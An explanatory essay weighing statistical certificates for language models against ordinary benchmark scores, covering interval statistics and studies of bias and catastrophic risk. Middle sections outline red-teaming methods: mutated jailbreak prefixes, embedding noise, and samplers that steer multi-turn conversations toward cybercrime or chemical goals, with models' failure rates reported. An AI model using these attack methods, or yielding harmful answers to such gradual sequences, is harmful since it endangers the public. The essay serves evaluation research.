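# Whether statistical certification of language models is more than benchmark scores with error bars

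## How a certificate and a benchmark score are produced

A statistical certificate for a language model is a confidence interval for how often the model's answers pass a stated check, when a program draws the prompts at random from a stated distribution. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a text called the prompt and produce an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, research groups have published such certificates for properties ranging from freedom from social bias to safe behaviour over a long conversation. They call this certification and describe the results as formal guarantees. Critics say a certificate is a benchmark score with an error bar, described in terms taken from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which a guarantee means a mathematical proof.

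Both sides agree on what evaluators actually do, which makes the procedures a good place to start.

### The benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions and a way of marking the answers. HumanEval, for instance, has 164 Python programming problems. The evaluator gives the model every question, has a judge mark each answer, and reports the share that pass. The judge can be a rule that compares the model's number with the correct one, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person.

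Many published results give only a score, without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for evaluators from the AI company Anthropic, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be luck. The blog post *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) found the same omission in system cards, the documents companies publish with new models. It also reprints a comment by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who wrote that the company measures error bars internally and blamed their absence from publications partly on "bad historical convention and laziness".

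Evaluators who do add an error bar usually report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move with a different set of questions. That presupposes a larger collection to draw questions from, but a benchmark is a fixed list, and its developers seldom chose the questions at random. Miller therefore assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population" of similar questions, and interprets the error bar as describing that larger collection.

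Evaluators can treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a wider universe of questions, but they don't have to, and they often don't say whether they do. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The same test results can be used to estimate both, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval to account for chance in which questions were chosen. The usual error bar suits generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

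### The certificate

To certify a model, the evaluator first writes a specification, which consists of a probability distribution over prompts and a rule that decides whether an answer passes. A program called the sampler then draws n prompts at random from that distribution. The model answers each one, a judge marks the answers, and the evaluator counts the passes, k. From n and k alone, the evaluator computes an interval for the pass rate, which is the probability that the model's answer to a randomly drawn prompt would pass. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a programming language for writing specifications, describes essentially this procedure.

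*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, applied both procedures to the same material, so they can be compared directly. The researchers took 250 unfinished sentences about professions from a public dataset and turned each into a pair of prompts that differed only in the gender of the person described. For the benchmark-style measurement, they gave each pair to the model five times, used an automatic detector to check the answers for bias, and averaged the results. For one type of certificate, they put the same random string of tokens in front of both prompts in a pair, then checked the model's answers with the detector. They drew 50 such strings for each pair, which gave one certificate per pair at 95% confidence.

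GPT-4 was unbiased 99.8% of the time on the plain prompts, and its certificates for random strings had average bounds of 0.92 and 1.0. These bounds are close to the best possible with 50 draws, since 50 passes out of 50 give a lower bound of about 0.93.

The sampler is the most inventive part of a certificate. A few lines of code can define a distribution over more random strings than anyone could list. Other samplers have more structure. One, which the Lumos paper reconstructs, uses a network of harmful questions in which questions of similar meaning are linked. It picks a starting question, follows links to two more, and puts all three to the model in one conversation. The judge records a pass only if all three answers are safe. Each draw is therefore a whole conversation, and the pass rate is the probability that a random conversation stays safe throughout.

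A certificate and a benchmark score both depend on the judge. In the bias study, the detector agreed with human raters in 76% of cases. An interval for the pass rate bounds how often the detector marks an answer as unbiased, but it does not account for the cases in which people would disagree with the detector. A benchmark score that relies on the same detector has the same problem.

### Independent draws and two sources of chance

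The interval calculation is valid only if the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that knowing the outcome of one draw doesn't help predict the next, and identically distributed means that every draw comes from the same distribution, with the same model and the same judge.

The questions in an ordinary benchmark may not be independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the test gives much less information than 2,500 independent questions would. When Miller accounted for this in real model results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

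A sampler can be designed to avoid the problem, but only if the other components also meet certain conditions. The Lumos paper (Chaudhary and colleagues) sets two for every outside tool that a specification calls. The tool must keep no memory between draws, so a language model acting as judge needs a fresh session each time and must not reuse stored responses. Its behaviour must also stay constant, as a frozen classifier's does. By the same reasoning, a company that updated its model partway through a run without notice would invalidate the certificate. Other kinds of testing also prevent carryover between trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same interval to control policies in a simulator, resets the simulator before every trial.

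Each draw is random in two ways. The sampler picks a prompt at random, and the model's response is random too, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software around it usually draws one accordingly. A model can therefore pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. NIST's *New Report*, which announces work by Keller and colleagues, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The two kinds of randomness contributed differently to these scores. The models answered each table problem fairly consistently, but some problems were much harder than others. The logic questions varied less in difficulty, and the models were less consistent from one attempt to the next.

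Miller calculates these shares for a model whose probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the model answers each question once, the choice of question contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single score, and the model's own randomness contributes 1/6. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the model's contribution. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

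Repeated attempts at a prompt do not count as extra prompts, so ten answers to each of 200 prompts make 200 independent observations, not 2,000. This is why Sanders, in his comment, called even the notion of "sample size" ambiguous for a benchmark with three topics, 150 questions and ten attempts at each. The standard certificate avoids this problem by drawing a new prompt each time and recording one pass or fail for it, so the pass rate averages over both the choice of prompt and the randomness in the model's answer.

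Miller advises against the shortcut of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its choice of words varies, because the evaluator would then be measuring a model that may behave differently from the one people use. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats temperature as part of what is being tested and gives separate intervals for two settings.

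### What 95% confidence means

The confidence level describes the procedure that produces the interval. If a very large number of evaluators each drew their own 200 prompts from the same distribution, tested the same model and computed an interval, their intervals would differ. With a valid 95% procedure, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. Statisticians call that proportion the procedure's coverage.

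Suppose the true pass rate is 0.93. Most of these evaluators will count between 179 and 193 passes, and nearly all of their intervals will include 0.93. One evaluator may draw an unusually hard batch and count only 176. Her interval will end at about 0.92, below the true rate, and she won't be able to tell from her 200 results. The 95% confidence level allows for about 5% of intervals to miss in this way, even when evaluators follow the procedure correctly.

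Certificate makers sometimes put this more loosely. The Lumos paper describes an interval that "contains the true probability p with probability" 95%, which is correct before the evaluator computes the interval. Once it is computed, the true rate either lies inside it or does not, and the 95% describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true rate.

The interval estimates the share of answers that pass; the 95% is not that share. Nor does the 95% apply to any particular prompt, so a model with a certified pass rate above 0.9 may fail one specific prompt every time. It also doesn't protect against a badly chosen distribution. If the sampler never produces questions in Spanish, the interval gives no information about performance on Spanish questions, at any level of confidence.

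### One score, two intervals

A model that passes 188 of 200 prompts scores 0.94. The standard error is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 / 200, or about 0.0168. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.033, so the usual error bar runs from 0.907 to 0.973. This is the normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval.

Certificates generally use the exact interval instead, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It contains the pass rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The lower end is 0.898, because at that true rate 188 or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 0.969, because at that rate 188 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In practice, software computes both ends from the Beta distribution, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, gives the formula for the lower one. For i.i.d. draws, the exact interval's coverage never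 falls below the stated level. This makes the interval somewhat wider, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls it conservative for that reason.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-approximation interval | 0.907 | 0.973 | 0.066 |
| Exact interval | 0.898 | 0.969 | 0.071 |

The ends differ by less than one percentage point. The difference between 0.907 and 0.898 is unlikely to change a decision about this model unless someone has set a threshold of 0.90. The choice of interval can matter more with fewer prompts or with scores near 100%, but in a case like this one, a certificate and a benchmark score with an error bar are nearly the same arithmetically. Any large difference between them must lie in where the 200 prompts came from, what the evaluator assumes about them, or what the evaluator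 claims afterwards.

### Verification, and the points in dispute

Formal verification of a neural network uses no samples. The user states a property that must hold for every input in a given set, and a verification program analyses the network's internal calculations until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between such programs. One of its regular tests is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers as input, and a proof covers every combination within the stated ranges. Existing verification methods do not scale to large language models, and certificate makers give this as their main reason for sampling. The largest network in the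 2026 contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while the smallest models in the bias study had seven billion. For another test, the organisers of that benchmark cut transformers, the type of network on which most language models rest, down to two or three layers. A verifier that used only inputs and outputs would in the worst case have to try every input, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, and Chaudhary and colleagues put the number of possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens at about 10 to the power of 10,000.

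Certificate makers and their critics disagree on five points. The first is whether declaring a distribution of prompts in advance supports conclusions that a fixed list of questions cannot. Certificate makers hold that it does, while critics reply that a careful benchmark already assumes such a distribution. The second is whether the exact interval is a real improvement on the ordinary error bar or rarely changes anything. The third is whether a pass rate on prompts from a researcher's sampler is a better guide than a benchmark score to how a model handles the prompts real users send. The fourth is how much is lost by replacing a proof about every input with a statement about a rate that holds with 95% confidence. The fifth is whether a result based on sampling should be called "certified" or a "formal guarantee".

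## The case that certificates add rigor

The fullest case for certificates comes from Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Isha Chaudhary is first author of most of the group's papers on certifying language models, and researchers at Amazon co-wrote two of the three studies below. Singh came to the subject from formal verification, and in 2019 he and three colleagues published a verifier for ordinary neural networks that the group's later papers still cite as state of the art.

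Singh's objection to ordinary testing predates the work on language models. Singh (2023), in *Trust and Safety with Certified AI*, argued that testing a network on a finite set of inputs cannot ensure that it is safe "in the wild", and presented certification as the way to close the gap. By 2026 he was making the same argument about chatbots and AI agents. The abstract for his 14 May talk, which Lummis (2026) announced in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, is on the event page, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*. In it he writes that many researchers dismiss formal verification as too rigid, complex or unscalable for the most advanced systems. They therefore rely on "less rigorous alternatives", namely benchmarks, adversarial attacks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He promises "a new class of efficient formal verification methods" that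 generalize better than standard evaluation, and calls for substantial investment in them.

One of the properties Singh lists is the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. The group's study of that risk relies entirely on sampling, so he evidently counts statistical certificates as formal verification. In a June keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) likewise credits the group with certifying such systems "with formal guarantees".

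### The objections to benchmarks

In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues object that a benchmark covers too few prompts, that its questions may already be in the model's training data, and that its score guarantees nothing about prompts outside the list. They also object that an adversarial attack proves a bad answer exists without showing how common such answers are.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use an example in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* to show how few of the possible conversations a benchmark covers. Suppose a benchmark has 20 scripted attacks, each a conversation of five questions. It can reveal at most 20 failures. Freely recombining its 100 questions, with repeats allowed, gives 100 to the power of 5, or ten billion, five-question conversations. If a certificate put the failure rate over that whole space between 0.4 and 0.6, then with high confidence at least four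 billion conversations could draw out a harmful answer. This count assumes that the sampler gives every conversation the same probability. Otherwise, 0.4 is a share of the probability and does not translate into a number of conversations.

A model may answer a benchmark question from memory if the question was in its training data. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that developers train on all the text they can find, including standard benchmarks. A sampler that writes each prompt at test time makes an exact repeat very unlikely. This protects only partly, because the group's prompts are new combinations of public material. Any developer could have trained on the unfinished sentences in the bias study, or on the jailbreaks (texts that users put in front of a request to make a model ignore its safety training).

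Chaudhary, Jain and Singh think the missing guarantee has already caused confusion. Some researchers have found that larger models withstand noise in their prompts, while others have found that noise distracts them. The three blame such contradictions on small, fixed test sets whose results do not generalize, but this is a conjecture, and the earlier studies may have differed in other ways.

### Why a rate, and why from outside the model

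A conventional verifier checks whether a property holds for every input in a set. The group considers this check useless for a language model because the answer is always no. Attackers keep finding prompts that defeat safety training, and Wang and colleagues assume that some conversation will draw a catastrophic answer out of any model. A test that every model fails cannot distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The group therefore asks how likely a model is to fail on a randomly drawn input, which gives evaluators a number they can compare across models.

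Finding that probability exactly would mean running every prompt in the distribution. Other researchers have methods for computing bounds that are certain to hold, without sampling, but Chaudhary and colleagues rule these out because they take too much computation and require the model's weights, which the makers of models such as GPT-4 do not publish. Existing verifiers also lose precision as networks grow, until their bounds are too loose to be useful. That leaves the black-box approach, in which the evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and accepts a bound that holds with 95% confidence. Because this argument works by elimination, its strength depends on how far verification tools have come.

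Statistical certification keeps some practices from formal verification. Verifiers usually prove local properties, which concern all inputs close to one chosen input. The bias certificates are similarly local, since every prompt in a distribution contains the same sentence and only the text before it varies. The group also writes its specifications as short programs, and Chaudhary and colleagues later designed Lumos for this purpose. Finally, the group wants an interval with guaranteed coverage. Chaudhary and colleagues checked the exact interval in a simulation with 1,000 intervals at each of ten true rates, and the share that contained the true rate was almost always above 95%.

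The group also presents this as a practical tool. A developer can use its own bias detector and sentences from its own line of business, draw more samples for tighter bounds, and choose between models based on the results.

### Bias under altered jailbreaks

The bias study, LLMCert-B (Chaudhary et al., ICLR 2025), illustrates the argument. Besides the 250 unfinished sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset, the researchers used 48 stereotypes from DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark. They turned each stereotype into two prompts, one about Black people and one about white people, and counted the pair of answers as biased if the model agreed with the stereotype for only one group.

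They issued separate certificates for each kind of prefix, for every sentence and stereotype, again from 50 draws each. Prefixes of random tokens made little difference on the BOLD sentences, where the average lower bound was 0.92 or 0.93 for every model. The more damaging prefixes started from a well-known jailbreak. One sampler kept all of the jailbreak's instructions, randomly mixed in instructions from another jailbreak, and occasionally replaced a token with a random one. The researchers expected these changes to strengthen the jailbreak and disguise it from models trained to resist the original. Another sampler added random noise to the jailbreak's embedding, the numerical form in which the model processes text. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on open models.

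Besides the benchmark-style measurement on plain prompts, they ran another with the original jailbreak in front of the prompts. The figures below all give the share of answers on the BOLD sentences that were unbiased.

| Model | Plain prompts | Original jailbreak | Altered jailbreaks, average bounds | Jailbreak plus noise, average bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.73–0.89 |
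| Vicuna 13B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 0.410 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.992 | 0.741 | 0.60–0.83 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.995 | 0.502 | 0.44–0.67 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.80–0.96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.92–1.0 | – |

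The newest of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

GPT-4 is the defenders' best example. It almost never gave biased answers to the plain prompts or with the original jailbreak, so a benchmark using either would have missed this bias. With altered jailbreaks, the average bounds put its rate of biased answers between 4% and 20%. This finding came from the altered prompts. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 12,500 of them (250 sentences with 50 draws each), and the percentage of unbiased answers would have shown the drop without any interval.

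The interval matters more in the rows with no biased answers, because even 50 unbiased answers out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% on a given sentence. Each average in the table is the mean of 250 lower or upper bounds, so it describes a typical certificate for one sentence. It is not a 95% interval for the model's overall rate, which 12,500 draws would determine far more precisely.

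Testing with new prompts does not always reveal more bias than testing with old ones. On the DecodingTrust stereotypes, Mistral 7B gave unbiased answers 72.9% of the time with the original jailbreak, but its average bounds on that rate with altered jailbreaks were 0.85 to 0.99. Vicuna 13B went from 76.2% to bounds of 0.92 to 1.0, and GPT-3.5 from 56.7% to bounds of 0.66 to 0.88. The alterations had weakened the jailbreak, so an evaluator with only the certificate would have thought the models safer than the benchmark showed. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this for Mistral and suggest tailoring the prefixes to each model. They also describe their specifications as covering average-case behaviour, since the sampler is not guaranteed to produce the worst prefixes.

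High bounds can also result from refusals. Llama, Claude and, on the stereotypes, GPT-4 often refused to answer, which the detector counts as a pass.

### Questions from a knowledge graph

LLMCert-C, which certifies reading comprehension, is closer to everyday use because its prompts contain no attacks. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) call it "a fundamentally different approach" from evaluation with fixed datasets.

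Its prompts come from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. Wikidata5m, built from Wikipedia, has about five million entities. PrimeKG covers medicine, with some 17,000 diseases and four million relations. To write a question from Wikidata5m, the sampler starts at a fixed entity and follows a random chain of links, at most five entities long. A chain might run from the television character Chandler Bing to the actor who played him and on to that actor's date of birth. It then picks at random among the names the database lists for each entity and relation, attaches the passages that contain the answer, and offers several answer options. The model passes if it chooses the right one.

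For PrimeKG, the researchers wrote nine question patterns by hand. One is for questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for a patient who also has another, and the sampler fills in the diseases.

The researchers certified each model on clean prompts and on noisy ones, in which they shuffled the passages and added distractors (passages about an entity that the model could mistake for a step in the chain). Each certificate used 250 draws, and there were 50 specifications for Wikidata5m and nine for PrimeKG. For the comparison benchmark, they wrote 50 fixed questions per specification, without shuffling, distractors or name changes. All the models date from 2024. The table gives the share of correct answers and, for the certificates, the average bounds.

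| Model | Wikidata5m: fixed questions | Clean | Noisy | PrimeKG: fixed questions | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.63 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.98 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
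| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.61 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.97 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Phi-3 3B | 0.58 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.32–0.45 | 0.92 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.48 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

Noisy prompts hurt every model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash declined most. Its average bounds on Wikidata5m fell from 0.72–0.83 to 0.43–0.56. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the upper bound on noisy prompts was consistently below the lower bound on clean ones. That holds for seven of these eight models on Wikidata5m but for only three on PrimeKG, where the other pairs of bounds touch or overlap. The effect has the same direction throughout, so the finding that noise hurts performance is sound.

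The prompts again deserve most of the credit. The fixed questions would also have revealed how badly distractors hurt performance if they had included any. On clean prompts, the benchmark and the certificates agreed well. The researchers tested 13 versions of the models, including compressed ones, on both graphs, and the benchmark score lay within the average clean-prompt bounds in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The score was usually in the upper half of the range, which the researchers interpret as a sign that benchmarks inflate performance, but for clean prompts the inflation is only a few percentage points.

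The interval is most useful for ranking models. The researchers conclude with high confidence that one model is better than another when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound, and they describe the resulting order as the first formal performance hierarchy. On Wikidata5m, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are clearly ahead of Phi-3 and Llama. The method also prevents some false conclusions. Phi-3 14B beat Llama 11B by 0.98 to 0.97 on the fixed PrimeKG questions, but their clean-prompt bounds overlap almost completely. An ordinary error bar would have prevented the same mistake, because the standard error of that one-point difference on 450 questions is also about one point.

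The researchers also conclude that compressing a model to four-bit precision, which stores each weight in fewer digits to save memory, worsens its comprehension, and they note that this contradicts earlier work. The compressed models did score lower in nearly every comparison. But the average bounds for the full and compressed versions overlap in every pair, so the conclusion is not a certified result under the researchers' own hierarchy rule. The evidence for it is the repeated pattern across models.

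The researchers want practitioners to see the certificates as "probabilistic bounds rather than absolute guarantees of model reliability", and they still consider human supervision essential in medicine.

### Harmful conversations

The group's most striking figure comes from Wang and colleagues' study of catastrophic risk, which uses a framework called C3LLM. The researchers took 68 harmful goals, 40 on cybercrime and 28 on chemical or biological harm, from HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. For each goal, three language models wrote related questions that looked less harmful than the goal itself, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They then linked pairs of questions with moderately similar meanings to form a network, which the Lumos work later reused.

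Four samplers drew conversations from each network:

- The random sampler picks questions without regard to the links, and puts a jailbreak in front of each with a probability of 20%.
- The path sampler follows links, so that each question leads naturally to the next.
- The targeted path sampler does the same but always ends on a question close to the harmful goal.
- The adaptive sampler reacts to the model. After an answer it tends to move closer to the goal, and after a refusal it tends to back away.

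GPT-4o judged a conversation to be a failure if any answer revealed the information that the goal was to obtain. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and sampler.

The bounds are for the failure rate, so lower is better. Each entry below gives the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 cybercrime goals, to two decimal places.

| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
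|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03–0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.20–0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09–0.31 | 0.23–0.51 | 0.31–0.60 | 0.32–0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37–0.66 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.39–0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65–0.89 | 0.40–0.69 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.57–0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 |

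These models came out between July 2024 and August 2025, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

The claim that one model has a certified risk above 70% comes from DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 0.72. Finding 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50 would produce bounds of about 0.72 and 0.94. A benchmark would have reported about 85%, while the interval led the researchers to emphasize a more cautious number. The 0.72 figure is a median, so half of the cybercrime goals had a lower bound at or below it. It also applies to only one sampler, and the same model's median lower bound was 0.47 on the path sampler.

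The ranking of the samplers also varies by model. Jailbreaks worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large but worst against Claude Sonnet 4, which was much more vulnerable to conversations that gradually led to the goal. Wang and colleagues traced part of this to context. A model that refuses a question on its own will sometimes answer it after several related, harmless ones, or give a more dangerous answer because the earlier questions show what the user wants. They regard Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest of the six models. The bounds clearly separate Nova Premier from the rest on the targeted path, although the researchers attribute its results largely to built-in filters that block unsafe content. But Claude's bounds overlap with those of gpt-oss-120b under every sampler.

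One comparison in the study helps separate the effect of the prompts from that of the interval. The researchers sent the model each of the 100 questions on its own, then ran the same questions as 20 scripted conversations of five questions each. They counted how often a certificate's lower bound exceeded the failure rate from these simpler tests by more than five percentage points. Each model has 160 cybercrime certificates, covering 40 goals and four samplers. For DeepSeek-R1, 157 of them exceeded the single-question rate by that margin, and 22 exceeded the scripted-conversation rate. Across all six models and both topics, 1,078 of 1,632 certificates exceeded the single-question rate by that margin, and 173 exceeded the scripted-conversation rate.

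So most of the gain came from holding a conversation at all, which a fixed list of scripts can also do. With 50 draws, a certificate's lower bound is often well over ten points below the observed rate, so a certificate may fail the test even when its sampler is more effective than the scripts. The scripted score is also imprecise, since it comes from only 20 conversations per goal. Wang and colleagues call the comparison rough.

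The Amazon co-authors make a larger claim in a post also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*. They write that the framework moves from "empirical spot-checking to statistical certification", and they fault existing benchmarks for offering one score instead of "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks". The certificates give confidence bounds on the average over a sampler's conversations, not on the worst case. An attacker who keeps only the conversations that work will succeed more often than that average, and the upper bound of 0.94 does not limit the attacker's success rate.

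## The case that certificates are ordinary evaluation under another name

Wang and colleagues could have reported their DeepSeek-R1 result as the share of random conversations that produced a harmful answer, with an error bar, without using the word "certified". If that description leaves nothing out, certification is a new name for ordinary evaluation.

No published critic appears to have argued this in full. Statisticians who study evaluation have made some of the points, and sceptics of formal verification have made others, usually with different targets in mind. Certificate makers concede several of them in their own papers. The following is a reconstruction of the whole argument at full strength:

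1. To certify a model, researchers collect prompts, run the model on them, mark the answers and count the passes. Anyone who runs a benchmark does the same.
2. The interval is a textbook method from 1934, and any evaluator can apply it to a benchmark score with a line of code.
3. A specification is a program that generates test questions, plus a script that marks the answers.
4. The researchers prove nothing about the model. They test a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the certificate gives no assurance about any particular prompt outside that fraction.
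5. "Formal" therefore describes the notation in which researchers write the test. The evidence about the model is a sample of its answers, yet people who read "formal guarantee" will credit it with the strength of a proof.

Critics can conclude from this that certificates add nothing to ordinary evaluation except a name or, more weakly, that they add something, but less than the name suggests. The stronger conclusion depends on the first three steps of the argument, which liken a certificate to a test. The weaker one depends on the last two, which compare a certificate with a proof, so it could hold even if the stronger one fails.

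### The procedure and the formula

Researchers who develop certificates accept the first step of this argument in almost the same words. In the Lumos paper, Chaudhary and colleagues list the same operations and call the result "a high-confidence estimate". The Amazon researchers who worked with Wang and colleagues describe the quantity they bound as an attack rate, the fraction of attacks that succeed, which red teamers also routinely report.

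Certificate makers also don't claim to have invented the formula. In their 2024 study of knowledge comprehension, Chaudhary and colleagues cite Clopper and Pearson and treat certification as "a probability estimation problem".

Statisticians have also urged benchmark users to adopt better intervals, and have not proposed a new name for the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the usual error bar on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation can fail and make the error bars too small. They recommend several alternatives that they describe as easy to implement. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial post, also recommends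 basic statistics and reanalyses a recent paper to show how to apply them. Some developers already report intervals. Miller mentions the Llama 3 technical report, which gave simple confidence intervals for some evaluations.

The second step still needs a qualification, because an interval's coverage depends on how the evaluator collects the results. Some evaluators add questions in batches, recalculate the interval after each batch and stop once it is narrow enough. *CELEUS*, a paper on efficient evaluation, points out that the stated 95% coverage can fail under this routine and proposes intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. The 1934 formula has the same limitation, because its coverage guarantee requires a sample size fixed without looking at the results, as well as independent draws.

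Defenders answer the first step of this argument by saying that certifiers draw their prompts at random from a stated distribution, while benchmark authors usually choose theirs. They answer the second by saying that using a textbook formula is a strength when the test meets the formula's conditions.

### The specification as a test generator

Certificate makers also come close to calling a specification a test generator. Chaudhary and colleagues say they use mathematical representations of prompts "instead of naively creating prohibitively large test sets". Their knowledge-graph program ends with a function called estimateProb, which returns the probability of a correct answer.

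Programmers have used test generators on ordinary software for decades. QuickCheck, for example, generates random inputs from a programmer's description and checks whether a stated property holds for each one, and its users call this testing.

The formal notation is of some use, however. Before they give the program, Chaudhary and colleagues define each part of a question, including the distractors. A distractor is an entity outside the chain that has the same relation to some entity in the chain as a later step does. The definition excludes entities that share the relation leading to the final answer, because those would be correct answers too. A looser description could have let them in, and the scoring script would then have marked some correct answers as wrong. Others can also rebuild the same test from the definition, which is harder when a benchmark paper explains in a paragraph how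 its questions were picked.

Lumos goes further in this direction. Chaudhary and colleagues define what a program in the language means in two ways. Operational semantics specifies what happens as the program runs, and denotational semantics assigns the program a mathematical object. Under these rules, the text of a specification determines which prompts it can produce and how likely each one is.

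That precision is useful to testers, but the specification is still a test generator. Defenders of certification reply that a generator with stated probabilities, unlike a bare list of questions, defines the population an interval describes.

### Why the strong form does not follow

The first two steps can be true while the strong form is false. Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's pass rate on a pool of 10,000 questions. The model has a 99% chance of answering each of 9,000 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 1,000, which are hard. Its pass rate on the pool is 94.1%.

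One evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. Her colleague picks 200 by hand and includes only four hard ones because they take longer to mark. Both run the model, count the passes and compute the exact interval. Her interval will contain the true pass rate, 0.941, at least 95% of the time. He will typically count about 196 passes, which gives an interval from 0.950 to 0.995, entirely above the true rate. Over many repeats with the same mix of questions, his interval would miss the true rate about four times in five.

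Both evaluators followed the same steps and used the same formula, but only one got an interval with the advertised coverage. The similarity of their procedures therefore cannot show that certificates add nothing. The strong form of the argument also requires ordinary benchmark questions to be as good as a random draw from the population of interest. Miller assumes this by positing a hypothetical collection of similar questions, but does not establish it.

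A critic can reply that the colleague ran a bad benchmark, and that a careful evaluator would have drawn the questions at random without needing the word "certificate". This is correct, and it changes the strong form into a claim about what evaluators could do. A certificate may still add something to what evaluators usually do, even if a careful evaluator could achieve the same thing by other means.

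The example also favours random drawing, because the evaluator wants to know about exactly this pool. A certifier's sampler might produce hard questions too rarely, and its interval would then mislead anyone interested in the pool as badly as the colleague's.

### What the sample leaves unproved

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification framework for regulating AI, directly concedes the fourth step. It contrasts its method with verification by SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. According to the paper, such solvers give absolute proofs about a network, while its own framework gives "a probabilistic approximation" and is subject to the usual difficulties of statistical estimation. The paper argues that regulators and legal frameworks should explicitly allow for the chance that the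 true failure rate exceeds the certified limit.

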